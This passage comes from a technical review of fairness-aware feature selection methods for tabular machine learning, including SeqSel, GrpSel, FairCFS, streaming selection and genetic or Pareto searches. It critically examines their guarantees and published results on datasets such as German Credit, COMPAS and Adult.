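for every prediction $y$, every setting $a$ of the admissible features and every pair of groups $s$ and $s'$. In the loan example, this means fixing the type and length of the loan, changing the applicant's race, and checking whether the chance of approval changes. If the model uses postcode, it does. If the model uses only the length of the loan, it doesn't.

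A causally fair rule can still produce large gaps between groups. Suppose 80% of one group and 50% of the other ask for short loans, and a lender approves exactly those applicants. The demographic parity difference is 0.30, but the rule is causally fair if loan length is admissible. Galhotra and colleagues state that causal fairness implies group fairness, but this doesn't always hold when the admissible features differ between groups.

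Nobody can intervene on an applicant's race, and analysts rarely know the full causal graph. Galhotra and colleagues therefore rely on a condition they can check in ordinary data. A classifier is causally fair if $I(\hat{Y};S \mid A) = 0$, meaning that among people with the same admissible features $A$, the prediction $\hat{Y}$ gives no information about the group $S$.

### How SeqSel chooses features

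SeqSel, the basic algorithm in the paper, addresses a common situation in which a team already has a table of data and wants to add columns from other sources. A model that uses only the admissible features is fair but often inaccurate, while a model that uses every column may be very unfair. SeqSel looks for the largest set of columns that the team can safely add, and it doesn't need the causal graph. It has two phases:

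1. Phase one tests whether each feature is independent of the protected attribute, given some subset of the admissible features. The subset may be empty. If any subset makes the feature independent, SeqSel keeps it.
2. Phase two takes the features that failed and tests whether each is independent of the outcome, given the admissible features and everything kept in phase one. SeqSel keeps those that are independent and discards the rest.

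Suppose the length of the loan is admissible and race affects the monthly instalment only through the length. Among people with loans of equal length, the instalment gives no information about race, so phase one keeps it. Postcode fails phase one because it is still linked to race among those people. Phase two keeps postcode only if it doesn't help predict repayment once the length and the instalment are known. Otherwise, SeqSel discards it.

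The proof that phase one is safe takes one line. For a model that uses the admissible features and a phase-one feature with values $x$,

$$P(\hat{Y} \mid do(S), do(A)) = \sum_x P(\hat{Y} \mid x, do(A))\,P(x \mid do(A)) = P(\hat{Y} \mid do(A))$$

The protected attribute $S$ drops out of the first factor in the sum because the model doesn't take it as an input. It drops out of the second because changing $S$ doesn't change $x$ once the admissible features are fixed. The sum therefore doesn't depend on $S$, which is the definition of causal fairness.

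Phase two needs a different argument because the protected attribute can still affect the features this phase keeps. Galhotra and colleagues assume that the classifier is Bayes optimal, meaning it uses the true probability of the outcome for every combination of inputs. Its predictions don't depend on a feature that adds no information about the outcome, so such a feature can't pass on the protected attribute's influence.

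Galhotra and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee for phase two depends on an optimal classifier, and real classifiers aren't optimal. A model trained on 800 applicants will give a useless postcode variable a small weight by chance, and race then influences the prediction through that variable. Galhotra and colleagues also see an advantage in real classifiers being able to use phase-two features to predict better, and they found that several such features did contribute to predictions. But the proof no longer applies in those cases. An analyst who wants the guarantee should stop after phase one, which in theory doesn't reduce accuracy.

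SeqSel can also reject a harmless feature. Suppose race affects loan length, loan length affects a customer's savings, and family wealth affects both loan length and savings. Savings are then linked to race through loan length, and comparing people with the same loan length doesn't remove the link, because those of different races will tend to differ in family wealth. Intervening on loan length would show that savings are harmless, but no independence test on these variables can. In simulations with graphs of 1,000 to 5,000 variables, Galhotra and colleagues found one variable that the algorithm missed for this reason.

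SeqSel needs the protected attribute to select features and check the results, but not to train the model or make predictions. Galhotra and colleagues also cite an extension to unrecorded protected attributes.

### Testing features in groups

SeqSel runs at least one test per feature, so the more features there are, the more false positives it is likely to produce. At a 1% significance level, about 10 of 1,000 harmless features will appear linked to the protected attribute by chance. A second algorithm, GrpSel, reduces the number of tests by testing many features at once. If the whole set is independent of the protected attribute, GrpSel keeps all of it. Otherwise it splits the set randomly in half and tests each half, repeating this down to single features if necessary. Phase two works the same way.

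With 1,024 features and one proxy, a single round of GrpSel takes 21 tests: one on the full set and two at each of ten levels of splitting. SeqSel takes 1,024. GrpSel loses this advantage when proxies are common, because almost every group then fails and has to be split. The number of admissible features also affects both algorithms, since four admissible features give 16 subsets to try.

Galhotra and colleagues tested both algorithms on Adult, COMPAS, German Credit and MEPS, a US survey of medical expenditure used to predict hospital visits. They used MEPS twice, once with only arthritis diagnosis as admissible and once with mental health added. The last two columns of the table show the link between the group and the outcome given the admissible features, measured as conditional mutual information. The first of these columns uses the true outcomes, and the second uses the predictions of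 a model with GrpSel's features.

| Data | Protected attribute | SeqSel tests | GrpSel tests | Link, true outcomes | Link, predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEPS, one admissible feature | race | 343 | 247 | 0.015 | 0.000 |
| MEPS, two admissible features | race | 420 | 390 | 0.014 | 0.000 |
| German Credit | age | 525 | 81 | 0.018 | 0.002 |
| COMPAS | race | 257 | 83 | 0.010 | 0.000 |
| Adult | sex | 125 | 23 | 0.030 | 0.010 |

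GrpSel avoided 85% of the tests on German Credit but only 7% on the second version of MEPS. Galhotra and colleagues conclude that the predictions are independent of the protected attribute on every dataset. This overstates the result for Adult, where a third of the original link remains.

The benefit of running fewer tests is clearest in artificial data with 1,000 records. With 500 features, SeqSel wrongly dropped about 5 that were independent of the protected attribute, and with 1,000 features it wrongly dropped about 47. GrpSel wrongly dropped none with up to 900 features and fewer than 5 with 1,000. SeqSel's 47 errors are several times what a 1% error rate would produce, so the tests themselves were probably unreliable when there were as many features as records.

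These figures count only features that the algorithms wrongly removed. Wrongly keeping a proxy is worse for fairness, and phase one keeps a feature whenever the test fails to find a link. *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* points out that a test that rarely rejects independence doesn't establish it. SeqSel therefore keeps more features when the sample is small, because the test misses weak links. Group testing may make this worse if one weak proxy is tested together with hundreds of harmless features.

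### Accuracy and fairness of the selected features

Galhotra and colleagues compared the two algorithms with six alternatives, mostly using logistic regression:

- the admissible features alone
- all the features
- Hamlet, which drops features that add little to prediction
- SPred, which trains a model to predict the protected attribute and drops the features that the model relies on most
- Capuchin, which adds and removes records to make the data causally fair
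- Fair-PC, which first reconstructs the causal graph from the data and then reads off the safe features

Using all the features gave the highest accuracy and the widest gaps in true and false positive rates. The admissible features alone gave narrow gaps but low accuracy. Hamlet didn't narrow the gaps, and SPred found only some of the proxies. Capuchin and Fair-PC did better, but not as well as SeqSel and GrpSel, which lost little accuracy.

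The resulting classifier's accuracy was 0.83 to 0.84 on MEPS and 0.73 to 0.76 on German Credit, depending on the significance level of the tests. About 70% of the customers in German Credit are good risks, so on the test set of 200 people, an accuracy of 0.73 means only about six more correct predictions than labeling everyone a good risk.

The fairness results were good except on COMPAS, where the admissible features were prior convictions, age and the severity of the charge. Galhotra and colleagues observed that these features were correlated with race and that this affected the classifier's fairness. The table still shows a link of zero for COMPAS because the link is measured only among people with the same admissible features. A model can therefore pass the causal test and still make more errors for one race than for the other.

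Galhotra and colleagues also tested the trained models on data in which they had changed how strongly the protected attribute affected the outcome through particular features. The gap in error rates stayed at zero for models using SeqSel's and GrpSel's features, but rose by up to 15% for methods that alter the training data, such as reweighing. This follows from the design, because changing the strength of a route doesn't affect a model that doesn't use the features along it. The result wouldn't hold if a change created a new route, for example by linking a previously neutral feature to race. *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* (2026) also uses causal graphs to study feature selection under such shifts.

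### Two coin flips that determine the group

The proofs also assume faithfulness. A dataset is faithful to its causal graph if every independence in the data reflects a missing or blocked route in the graph. Without this assumption, SeqSel and GrpSel can fail even if every test result is correct.

Suppose a database has two yes-or-no codes that reveal a person's group only in combination, like the pair of answers in the first section. The first code is set by a fair coin flip, and the second is the same as the first for people in one group and the opposite for people in the other.

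SeqSel tests each code separately and keeps both, because each on its own is independent of the group. GrpSel first tests the pair and correctly detects a link to the group. It then splits the pair and tests each code alone. Both pass, so GrpSel keeps them too. If past decisions favoured one group, an optimal classifier with access to both codes would reconstruct the group and reproduce the favouritism.

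Assuming faithfulness rules this case out. An arrow runs from the group to the second code, yet the two are independent, so the data isn't faithful to the graph. In faithful data, features that are separately independent of the group are also jointly independent of it. GrpSel depends on this property, and so does the paper's theorem that combining two safe sets always gives a safe set. The theorem's conclusion fails in this case because the two codes are safe separately but not together.

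It is less clear how much this matters in practice. The pattern, known as exclusive or (XOR), is probably the best-known violation of faithfulness, according to *High-Order Markov Blanket Discovery via a k-Order Relaxation of the Faithfulness Assumption* (Lee, Krishnamoorthy and Piatkowski, 2026). Exact violations are rare in the mathematical sense that almost any small change in the probabilities removes them. But Lee and colleagues note that limited samples can produce the same effect even when the underlying distribution is faithful.

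Suppose the first code is "yes" for 52% of people instead of 50%. The second code is then "yes" for 52% of one group and 48% of the other, so it is no longer independent of the group. But with 500 people in each group, the standard error of that difference is about 3.2 percentage points, so a test at the 1% level would usually miss the 4-point difference, even though the two codes together still determine the group exactly.

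Lee and colleagues propose repeating each test with up to $k$ other variables held fixed before concluding that two variables are unrelated. In one simulation, an outcome usually equals 1 when exactly one of three inputs does. With 100 records, a standard method found 28% of the relevant variables, while theirs found all of them with $k = 2$. With 1,000 records, both methods found all of them. The paper isn't about fairness, but testing the second code with the first held fixed would expose the link to the group. This approach requires many more tests, and because 1,000 features form 499,500 pairs, false alarms would again become a problem.

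Another option is to examine the trained model. *Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features* (Cooper and Bousdira, 2026) discusses a classifier that copies a protected attribute, where that attribute is the XOR of two other features. The usual test of unawareness requires that two people who differ only in the protected attribute get the same decision. The classifier passes because the other features determine the attribute, so no two such people exist.

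They propose looking instead at explanations, meaning minimal sets of feature values that guarantee the decision, and discarding any explanation that a more general one covers. In the example, "both codes differ" describes a person's two particular answers, whereas group membership covers everyone with the same decision. Only group membership remains as an explanation, so the decision counts as unfair. This method detects the problem, but the analyst must know the exact rules that connect the features, and the general check takes a lot of computation. It also evaluates a finished model rather than selecting features.

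### Who decides what is admissible

SeqSel takes the list of admissible features as given, and it can keep or discard the same feature in the same data depending on that list. Suppose race affects postcode, and postcode affects the value of a person's home. If postcode is admissible, home value is independent of race given postcode, so phase one keeps home value. If only the length of the loan is admissible, home value is still linked to race and fails phase one, and SeqSel discards it if it helps to predict repayment.

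In their experiments, Galhotra and colleagues treat age as the protected attribute in German Credit but as admissible in COMPAS and Adult. In Adult they also treat occupation, education and weekly hours as admissible. If employers kept women out of well-paid occupations, a model based on occupation would reproduce the effect and still pass the causal test.

Ling, Xu and colleagues (2023) argue that the selection of admissible features is unreliable because there are no clear criteria for it. Cooper and Bousdira leave the choice to experts in each field, because what counts as discrimination depends on the application and the law. They also warn against protecting every feature logically tied to a protected one. For example, only employed people can be on maternity leave, but that isn't a reason to treat employment as protected.

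Removing the choice from the method wouldn't settle whether a lender may rely on home value. An explicit list at least lets a regulator or an applicant challenge the decision. The more serious risk is that a data scientist fills in the list without consulting anyone and then reports the result as proven fair.

### FairCFS

Ling and colleagues developed FairCFS, an algorithm that needs no list of admissible features. It uses a variable's Markov blanket, the smallest set of other variables that makes all the rest irrelevant to it. The outcome's blanket is therefore an ideal set of features for prediction. In a faithful graph, a variable's blanket consists of its direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects.

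FairCFS finds one blanket for the outcome and one for the protected attribute, and considers only features in the outcome's blanket. It keeps a feature outside the protected attribute's blanket if the feature is independent of the attribute given that blanket. It keeps a feature in both blankets only if conditioning on some subset of the attribute's blanket makes the feature independent of the attribute.

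In theory, the rule for features outside the protected attribute's blanket excludes none of them, because every variable outside the blanket is by definition independent of the attribute given the blanket. Suppose race affects postcode, postcode affects a person's insurance premium, and the premium affects repayment. Postcode is in the blanket of race and the premium isn't, so FairCFS keeps the premium, even if it is almost a copy of postcode. Changing a person's race would then change the premium and hence the prediction. The paper's proof covers only the case in which the blanket stays fixed. In effect, FairCFS treats the protected attribute's blanket as admissible without anyone having judged whether it should be.

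Ling and colleagues tested FairCFS on seven datasets. The table gives their results for logistic regression. The reference is CFS, which selects the outcome's Markov blanket and ignores fairness. Each cell lists the results for CFS, SeqSel and FairCFS in that order.

| Data | Records | Protected attribute | Accuracy | Demographic parity difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 1,000 | age | 0.727 / 0.698 / 0.698 | 0.108 / 0.072 / 0.012 |
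| COMPAS | 6,172 | sex | 0.676 / 0.630 / 0.572 | 0.241 / 0.104 / 0.035 |
| Credit card clients | 30,000 | sex | 0.806 / 0.779 / 0.779 | 0.026 / 0.000 / 0.000 |
| Law school | 20,798 | race | 0.892 / 0.890 / 0.890 | 0.006 / 0.001 / 0.000 |
| Open University students | 21,562 | sex | 0.686 / 0.681 / 0.680 | 0.013 / 0.009 / 0.000 |
| School pupils, mathematics | 395 | sex | 0.919 / 0.821 / 0.919 | 0.130 / 0.095 / 0.136 |
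| School pupils, Portuguese | 649 | sex | 0.928 / 0.875 / 0.928 | 0.060 / 0.094 / 0.057 |

Ling and colleagues describe FairCFS's accuracy as comparable to that of other methods, but on COMPAS it is ten percentage points lower than CFS's.

The zeros in the last column are also suspicious. In the credit card data, 77.88% of clients didn't default, and SeqSel and FairCFS both have an accuracy of exactly 0.7788. The models almost certainly predicted "no default" for everyone, which treats men and women identically but is useless to a lender. The gaps of exactly zero on the law school and Open University data suggest the same thing, and the accuracy on the German data is no better than a model would get by labeling everyone a good risk. FairCFS's best fairness results may therefore come largely from removing so much information that the classifier could no longer distinguish between people.

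FairCFS performs less consistently on the two small school datasets. On the mathematics data, its demographic parity difference is larger than that of SeqSel and slightly larger than that of CFS. Ling and colleagues attribute this to the independence tests, which need more data to identify the blankets reliably. Like SeqSel, FairCFS needs the protected attribute for selection and checking but not for training or prediction.

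### Features that arrive over time

Some organisations keep adding columns to their data. For example, a bank that wants to detect fraud may compute a customer's largest, smallest and average transactions over ten seconds, a day or a week, and later add other variants. Repeating the whole selection for each new column is slow, so two methods from 2024 update the existing selection instead, using the same pair of blankets as FairCFS.

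*Fairness-Aware Streaming Feature Selection with Causal Graphs* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents SFCF, which tests whether each arriving feature is relevant, redundant or irrelevant, first to the outcome and then to the protected attribute. The strictest version, SFCF-RI, keeps only the features in the outcome's Markov blanket that are irrelevant to the protected attribute.

This removes useful information, so the other versions look for replacements among features that had been redundant. For example, if income made a record of savings redundant and SFCF removes income as a proxy, savings may become useful again. SFCF-AD1 adds such replacements if they aren't linked to the protected attribute, and SFCF-AD2 adds those that are. The paper calls the unlinked features "admissible", a term that has a different meaning in SeqSel.

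The table averages the published results for logistic regression over five datasets.

| Method | Share of features used | Accuracy | Equalized odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 100% | 0.792 | 0.223 |
| Protected attribute deleted | 95% | 0.785 | 0.151 |
| Reweighing | 100% | 0.766 | 0.114 |
| SFCF-RI | 14% | 0.746 | 0.136 |
| SFCF-AD1 | 26% | 0.748 | 0.104 |
| SFCF-AD2 | 46% | 0.754 | 0.121 |

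SFCF-AD1 cuts the equalized odds difference by more than half compared with using all features. Deleting only the protected attribute achieves about 60% of that reduction with almost no loss of accuracy. Reweighing comes close to SFCF-AD1 on fairness and is nearly two points more accurate, although it uses every feature.

SFCF-AD1 loses more than four percentage points of accuracy on average, although Zhang and colleagues say in their introduction that average accuracy is virtually unchanged. On one dataset, SFCF-AD1 kept only one of 12 features, and accuracy fell from 0.679 to 0.550. Speed is the clearer advantage. SFCF-RI took 2.4 seconds on average, whereas the slowest competitor, which constructs new features, took more than a week on the largest set of features.

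*Fair Streaming Feature Selection* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces FairSFS, which follows a simpler rule. When a new feature arrives, FairSFS tests whether it is linked to the protected attribute, given the features already in that attribute's blanket. If so, it adds the feature to the blanket. Otherwise, it selects the feature if it adds information about the outcome. After each arrival, it rechecks the blanket and selects any feature that is useful for prediction and has no link to the protected attribute when nothing else is held fixed.

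This rule can select different features from the same set depending on the order in which they arrive, so an applicant's treatment could depend on which of two columns an engineer added first. In the insurance example, if postcode arrives first, it enters the blanket, the premium is independent of race given postcode, and FairSFS selects the premium. If the premium arrives first, it enters the blanket itself because it is linked to race. The later check doesn't remove it, because the link remains when postcode isn't held fixed.

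Duan and colleagues used the same seven datasets as Ling and colleagues. With logistic regression on COMPAS, FairSFS reduced the demographic parity difference to 0.018, compared with 0.072 to 0.256 for four streaming methods that ignore fairness, but its accuracy was 0.571, compared with 0.661 to 0.678 for the others. Duan and colleagues acknowledge considerable losses on COMPAS and German Credit. On the credit card data, FairSFS has the same problem as FairCFS, again with an accuracy of 0.7788 and gaps of exactly zero.

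Neither streaming method requires the protected attribute for training or prediction, but both need it for selection. The organisation must keep the attribute linked to its records for as long as new columns arrive, so it can't use a sample once and then delete it. It also needs the attribute to check each updated model.

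## Searching for feature subsets by training and testing models

Filters and causal tests assess features before anyone trains a model on them. A wrapper method trains a model on each candidate subset and measures the gap between groups in its predictions. It can therefore flag the pair of coin-flip codes that SeqSel and GrpSel accepted. If past decisions favoured one group, a decision tree trained on both codes would reproduce the favouritism, and the pair would get a poor fairness score. A logistic regression adds up the separate effects of its inputs, so it would show no gap and the pair would pass. The fairness of a subset may therefore depend on the type of model trained on it.

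A wrapper measures accuracy and fairness on records the model hasn't seen, and uses the results to propose better subsets. At one second per model, testing every subset of 20 features would take 12 days, and testing every subset of 40 would take about 35,000 years. Most wrappers therefore test only a small share of the subsets and can't guarantee finding the best one. The Adult dataset has only 14 features, so a wrapper could test all 16,383 subsets in less than five hours at the same speed.

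Testing many subsets also makes lucky results more likely. Suppose an analyst checks each subset on 200 customers from German Credit, 138 men and 62 women, and the model approves about three quarters of them. The standard error of the gap in approval rates is then nearly seven percentage points. Among thousands of subsets, some will produce a gap close to zero by chance, and the search will favour them. The final subset therefore needs a test on records not used in the search.

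### A weighted sum of accuracy and unfairness

The simplest way to pursue both aims is to combine them into one number. Belitz, Jiang and Bosch (2021), in *Automating Procedurally Fair Feature Selection in Machine Learning*, add features one at a time. At each step they choose the feature that maximises

$$\text{accuracy} - w \times \text{unfairness}$$

Accuracy here means AUC, and the analyst sets the weight $w$. Suppose adding income would give a model an AUC of 0.80 and a gap between groups of 0.12, while adding years in job would give 0.75 and 0.05. With $w = 0$, the method adds income. With $w = 1$, it adds years in job, because that feature's score of $0.75 - 0.05 = 0.70$ is higher than income's $0.80 - 0.12 = 0.68$. The choice switches at about $w = 0.71$.

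Belitz and colleagues tested five weights from 0 to 4 on four datasets, one of them simulated, with three types of classifier and six measures of unfairness. In most combinations, higher weights reduced both unfairness and accuracy. In a few, unfairness was low from the start, and changing the weight affected neither. Higher weights also made the method less likely to select protected attributes and other features linked to unfairness.

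The paper concludes that the method reduces accuracy only when it also reduces unfairness by an equivalent amount. But the weight $w$ determines what counts as equivalent. At $w = 4$, a single step can lower AUC by almost four points to narrow the gap by one point.

A weighted sum can also miss good compromises. Suppose three subsets have these results:

| Subset | AUC | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|
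| A | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.74 | 0.12 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.00 |

B beats A only if the weight is above 0.75, and it beats C only if the weight is below 0.33, so no weight makes B the best choice. But an organisation that can't accept a gap above 0.15 or an AUC below 0.72 would want B. *Enforcing Constraints for Machine Learning Systems via Declarative Feature Selection* (Neutatz, Biessmann and Abedjan, 2021) describes a method that lets users set such limits directly, on fairness as well as on privacy and running time.

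### One generation of a genetic algorithm

Adding one feature at a time can overlook features that are useful only together. A genetic algorithm instead keeps a population of subsets and recombines the better ones. In *Fair Feature Selection with a Lexicographic Multi-Objective Genetic Algorithm*, Brookhouse and Freitas use a population of 100 subsets and run the algorithm for 50 generations. They write each subset as a string of ones and zeros, with a one for each feature it includes.

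Suppose a lender has six features, in the order income, postcode, years in job, phone model, savings and loan length. The string 110010 means income, postcode and savings. One generation then works as follows:

1. The algorithm scores all 100 subsets. For each one it splits the training data into three parts, trains a random forest on two of them and tests it on the third, and then rotates the parts.
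2. It copies the best subset unchanged into the next generation.
3. It draws two subsets at random and keeps the better one as a parent. A second draw produces the other parent. Suppose the parents are 110010 and 101001.
4. It usually swaps some of the parents' digits at random positions. Swapping the second and sixth digits gives 100011 and 111000.
5. It flips each digit with a probability of 5%. Flipping the third digit of the first child gives 101011, which means income, years in job, savings and loan length.
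6. It repeats steps 3 to 5 until the new generation is full.

The first generation of feature subsets is random. The chance of including each feature rises from 10% for the first subset to 50% for the last, so the search starts with both small and large subsets.

Steps 2 and 3 require a rule for deciding which of two subsets is better. The rule isn't obvious, because one subset may be more accurate and the other fairer.

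### Pareto fronts

One subset dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front consists of the subsets that no other subset dominates. In the table above, A, B and C are all on the front, so a Pareto search would return all three for the analyst to choose from.

Rehman, Nadeem and Malik (2022), in *Fair Feature Subset Selection using Multiobjective Genetic Algorithm*, search for the front with NSGA-II, a widely used algorithm that sorts the population into layers. The first layer is the current front, the second is the front that would remain without the first, and so on. The next generation's parents come from the top layers. If a layer has more subsets than there are places left for parents, the algorithm picks those whose results differ most from their neighbours', which spreads the search along the front.

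Their objectives are the demographic parity difference and the F1 score, a measure of how well a model identifies the favourable class:

$$F1 = \frac{2TP}{2TP + FP + FN}$$

$TP$, $FP$ and $FN$ are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. Rehman and colleagues tested three kinds of model on German Credit and Adult. They also ran a simpler genetic algorithm with fairness as its only objective. The table shows the results of that search, with the figure for all features first and for the selected features second.

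| Data | Model | Accuracy | F1 | Demographic parity difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | logistic regression | 75% / 70% | 0.833 / 0.82 | 0.080 / 0.000 |
| German Credit | XGBoost | 74% / 69% | 0.82 / 0.80 | 0.015 / 0.000 |
| German Credit | support vector machine | 70% / 70% | 0.82 / 0.82 | 0.000 / 0.000 |
| Adult | logistic regression | 80% / 76% | 0.466 / 0.118 | 0.108 / 0.009 |
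| Adult | XGBoost | 87% / 76% | 0.711 / 0.001 | 0.177 / 0.001 |
| Adult | support vector machine | 79% / 76% | 0.26 / 0.000 | 0.020 / 0.000 |

### Perfect parity from approving everyone

A lender could match the apparently successful German results, in which the gap disappears and F1 barely changes, by approving everyone. Of every 100 customers in the dataset, 70 are good risks. Approving all 100 gives 70 true positives, 30 false positives and no false negatives, so accuracy is 70% and F1 is 140/170, or 0.82. The approval rate is 100% in both groups, so the demographic parity difference is zero.

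Logistic regression with its selected features has exactly these figures, so it almost certainly approves everyone. The support vector machine has the same figures with all 20 features, so it was probably useless before the search began. XGBoost with its selected features is slightly less accurate than approving everyone.

On Adult, the models do the opposite and predict a low income for almost everyone. About 76% of people in the dataset have lower incomes, so predicting a low income for everyone is 76% accurate. XGBoost's F1 of 0.001 means it correctly identifies fewer than one in a thousand of the people with high incomes.

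Any search that minimises a gap between groups can reduce it to zero with a model that ignores its inputs, even when the gap is the equalized odds difference. A model that approves everyone has true and false positive rates of 1 in both groups, and a model that rejects everyone has rates of 0, so the difference is zero in either case. FairCFS appears to have reached this solution on the credit card data, and a search that trains thousands of models is even more likely to find it.

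A Pareto search with two objectives doesn't remove constant predictions, because they are a valid result at the fairest end of the front. Rehman and colleagues report nearly the same fairest results for NSGA-II as for the simpler search. At the other end, the best F1 on German Credit was 0.86 for all three models, but their gaps were 0.09, 0.06 and 0.045, each wider than with all features. Neither end improves both accuracy and fairness, so any real improvement would have to come from the middle of the front.

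A better measure of accuracy makes constant predictions easy to spot. Brookhouse and Freitas use the geometric mean of sensitivity, which is the true positive rate, and specificity, which is the share of truly unfavourable cases that the model gets right:

$$GM = \sqrt{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{specificity}}$$

A model that approves everyone has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, so it scores zero on this measure. The measure was chosen to offset the fairness measures' tendency to favour such models.

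### Putting accuracy first

Brookhouse and Freitas rank the aims instead of searching for a Pareto front. When their algorithm compares two subsets, it picks the one with the higher geometric mean if the difference is more than 0.01. Otherwise, it picks the fairer one. They argue that users find it easier to rank their aims than to choose numerical weights.

The algorithm measures fairness in four ways: demographic parity, the gap in false positive rates, the gap in false negative rates, and consistency, which is how often similar people get the same prediction. Since no measure is clearly the best, it compares two subsets under all 24 possible orders of the four. In each order, the winner is the subset that does better on the first measure where the two differ by more than 0.01, and the subset that wins more orders is considered fairer. The result is the same as a simple majority vote among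 the measures with a difference that large, because each of them decides an equal share of the orders. A subset that is slightly better on two measures therefore beats one that is far better on only one.

Brookhouse and Freitas tested the genetic algorithm on 21 problems, each pairing one of seven datasets with a protected attribute. They compared it with using all features and with forward selection that optimized only accuracy. The table shows the number of problems on which the genetic algorithm was better, with an asterisk for statistically significant differences.

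| Measure | Better than all features | Better than forward selection |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean | 10 of 21 | 12 of 21 |
| Demographic parity | 13 of 21 | 15 of 21* |
| Consistency | 6 of 21 | 16 of 21 |
| False positive rates | 15 of 21* | 15 of 21* |
| False negative rates | 13 of 21 | 15 of 21* |

The comparison with all features is the more demanding test, since forward selection didn't consider fairness. In that comparison, only one of the four fairness measures improved significantly. On COMPAS, with race as the protected attribute, the demographic parity difference fell from 0.23 to 0.17 and the gap in false positive rates from 0.18 to 0.10, while the geometric mean fell from 0.75 to 0.73.

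Accuracy can fall even when the algorithm ranks it first. On Adult, with age as the protected attribute, the geometric mean fell from 0.76 to 0.65. The rule for copying the best subset may explain this. The algorithm finds the most accurate subset, shortlists all those within 0.01 of it, and can copy a fairer one from the shortlist instead. The most accurate subset may then disappear. The next generation can lose another 0.01, and these losses can add up over 50 generations.

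### Pareto and priority searches compared

In *Fair Feature Selection*, Brookhouse and Freitas (2023) compared their algorithm with a Pareto search based on NSGA-II. Both used random forests, the same accuracy measure and the same four fairness measures. The Pareto search averaged the fairness measures into one objective. A Pareto search returns many subsets, so they used the priority rule to pick one from its front.

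The priority search was more accurate on 18 of the 21 problems and the Pareto search on 3 (p = 0.001). On each fairness measure, the priority search did better on 11 problems and worse on 10, which was not a significant difference. Choosing subsets by the priority rule favours the priority search, so Brookhouse and Freitas also compared its single subset for each problem with every subset on the Pareto fronts. Across the 21 problems, the priority search's subset dominated 909 of the 5,170 Pareto subsets, and 56 dominated it. The remaining 81% were better in one respect and worse in the other.

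A likely reason is that the Pareto search covers the whole front, including fair but inaccurate models, while the priority search concentrates on accurate ones. An organisation that has decided to put accuracy first gains little from exploring the rest of the front, but one that hasn't decided may want to see all of it, even if each part is less well explored.

The evidence has some weaknesses. Twelve of the problems come from two small datasets of school pupils, although the priority search is also more accurate on eight of the other nine. The consistency scores in the Pareto results for the pupils are all exact fractions for groups of about 40 or 65, so these results appear to come from a single test group of that size. The priority results look like averages over ten groups. The individual comparisons are therefore noisy, but this shouldn't favour either method systematically. Ten of the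 priority search's rows also list different protected attributes from the same rows in the earlier paper. Matching them to the earlier labels leaves the accuracy result at 18 to 3.

### Searching with more objectives

Some searches add objectives, such as using fewer features. Njoku, Abelló and colleagues (2023), in *A data-science pipeline to enable the Interpretability of Many-Objective Feature Selection*, use six objectives: the number of features, balanced accuracy, F1, overlap between features, demographic parity and equalized odds. They start with single-feature subsets and search with NSGA-III, a successor to NSGA-II designed for more objectives.

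With six objectives, few subsets are worse than another on all of them, so the front becomes large. On 101,766 hospital records of patients with diabetes, the search returned 52 subsets for predicting readmission. Their balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, ranged from 0.505 to 0.542. Guessing gives 0.5, so none of the subsets would be much use to a hospital, however fair it was.

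Njoku and colleagues help the analyst choose by ranking the subsets with a weight for each objective, calculated from how the results vary across the front. On the diabetes data, the number of features got the highest weight and equalized odds the lowest. Because the weights reflect this variation and not a judgement of what matters, an analyst who cares about fairness should set them by hand.

The same group later tested the approach on 15 datasets, searching for models that balanced complexity, performance and fairness (Njoku, Abelló and colleagues, 2025, *Towards fair machine learning using many-objective feature selection*). They report significantly higher accuracy and better demographic parity and equalized odds than three baselines, one of them IBM's fairness toolkit AI Fairness 360. This is broader evidence than most wrapper studies offer, but an organisation's results still depend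 on which subset it picks from the front.

### Tree search

Ge, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Debasing Tabular Data via Actionable Explanations for Fair Machine Learning*, arrange the subsets as a tree. The root is the empty set, and each branch adds one feature. Their method, PRIMCT, uses Monte Carlo tree search, which tries random continuations of a branch and records how well they score. It then picks the branch $v$ with the highest value of

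$$\text{average score}(v) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln n(\text{parent})}{n(v)}}$$

where $n$ counts visits. The second term is large for branches the search has rarely visited, so it doesn't settle too early on the first good one. A higher $c$ means more exploration.

PRIMCT's score combines each feature's contribution to accuracy, how well the features together separate the classes, and a penalty for redundancy. It doesn't include a measure of fairness. Ge and colleagues use group information only to evaluate the result, so PRIMCT doesn't search for fair subsets as the genetic algorithms do.

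PRIMCT's largest reported gain is on Adult, where accuracy rose from 63.3% to 76.7% and the demographic parity difference fell from 0.175 to 0.062. The baseline was Gopher, a system that traces bias to particular groups of training records. But predicting a low income for everyone is about 75% accurate on Adult, so Gopher was less accurate than a constant prediction and PRIMCT only slightly more accurate. On German Credit, accuracy rose from 79.0% to 80.0% and the demographic parity difference fell from 0.094 to 0.075.

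Ge and colleagues also describe changing the values of some features, such as credit history, and report the same accuracy and fairness figures for that step as for selection, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from selection. The features they highlight on the Adult dataset include gender, so a model using those features would need each person's gender to make a prediction.

### Hiding or shuffling one feature

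An analyst may want to know how much one feature contributes to bias before deciding whether to remove it. Little, Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Feature Importance Scores via Feature Occlusion and Permutation*, propose two scores. Occlusion trains one model with the feature and another without it:

$$\text{score}(j) = \text{bias without feature } j - \text{bias with all features}$$

If removing a feature cuts the demographic parity difference from 0.15 to 0.12, its score is −0.03. A negative score means the feature makes the model less fair. Permutation keeps the feature but shuffles its values among the records before retraining, which breaks its link to the other variables while preserving its distribution.

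In a simulation with ten features, both scores were strongly negative for the two features linked to both the group and the outcome. On the Adult dataset, being a husband had the most negative score. Weekly hours contributed to both bias and accuracy, so removing that feature would trade some accuracy for less bias. On the German Credit dataset, the length and size of the loan helped prediction without adding to bias.

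Both scores can miss a proxy that has a close substitute. If a dataset contains postcode and district, a model without postcode can use district instead, so the bias barely changes. Each feature then looks harmless, although removing both would reduce the bias.

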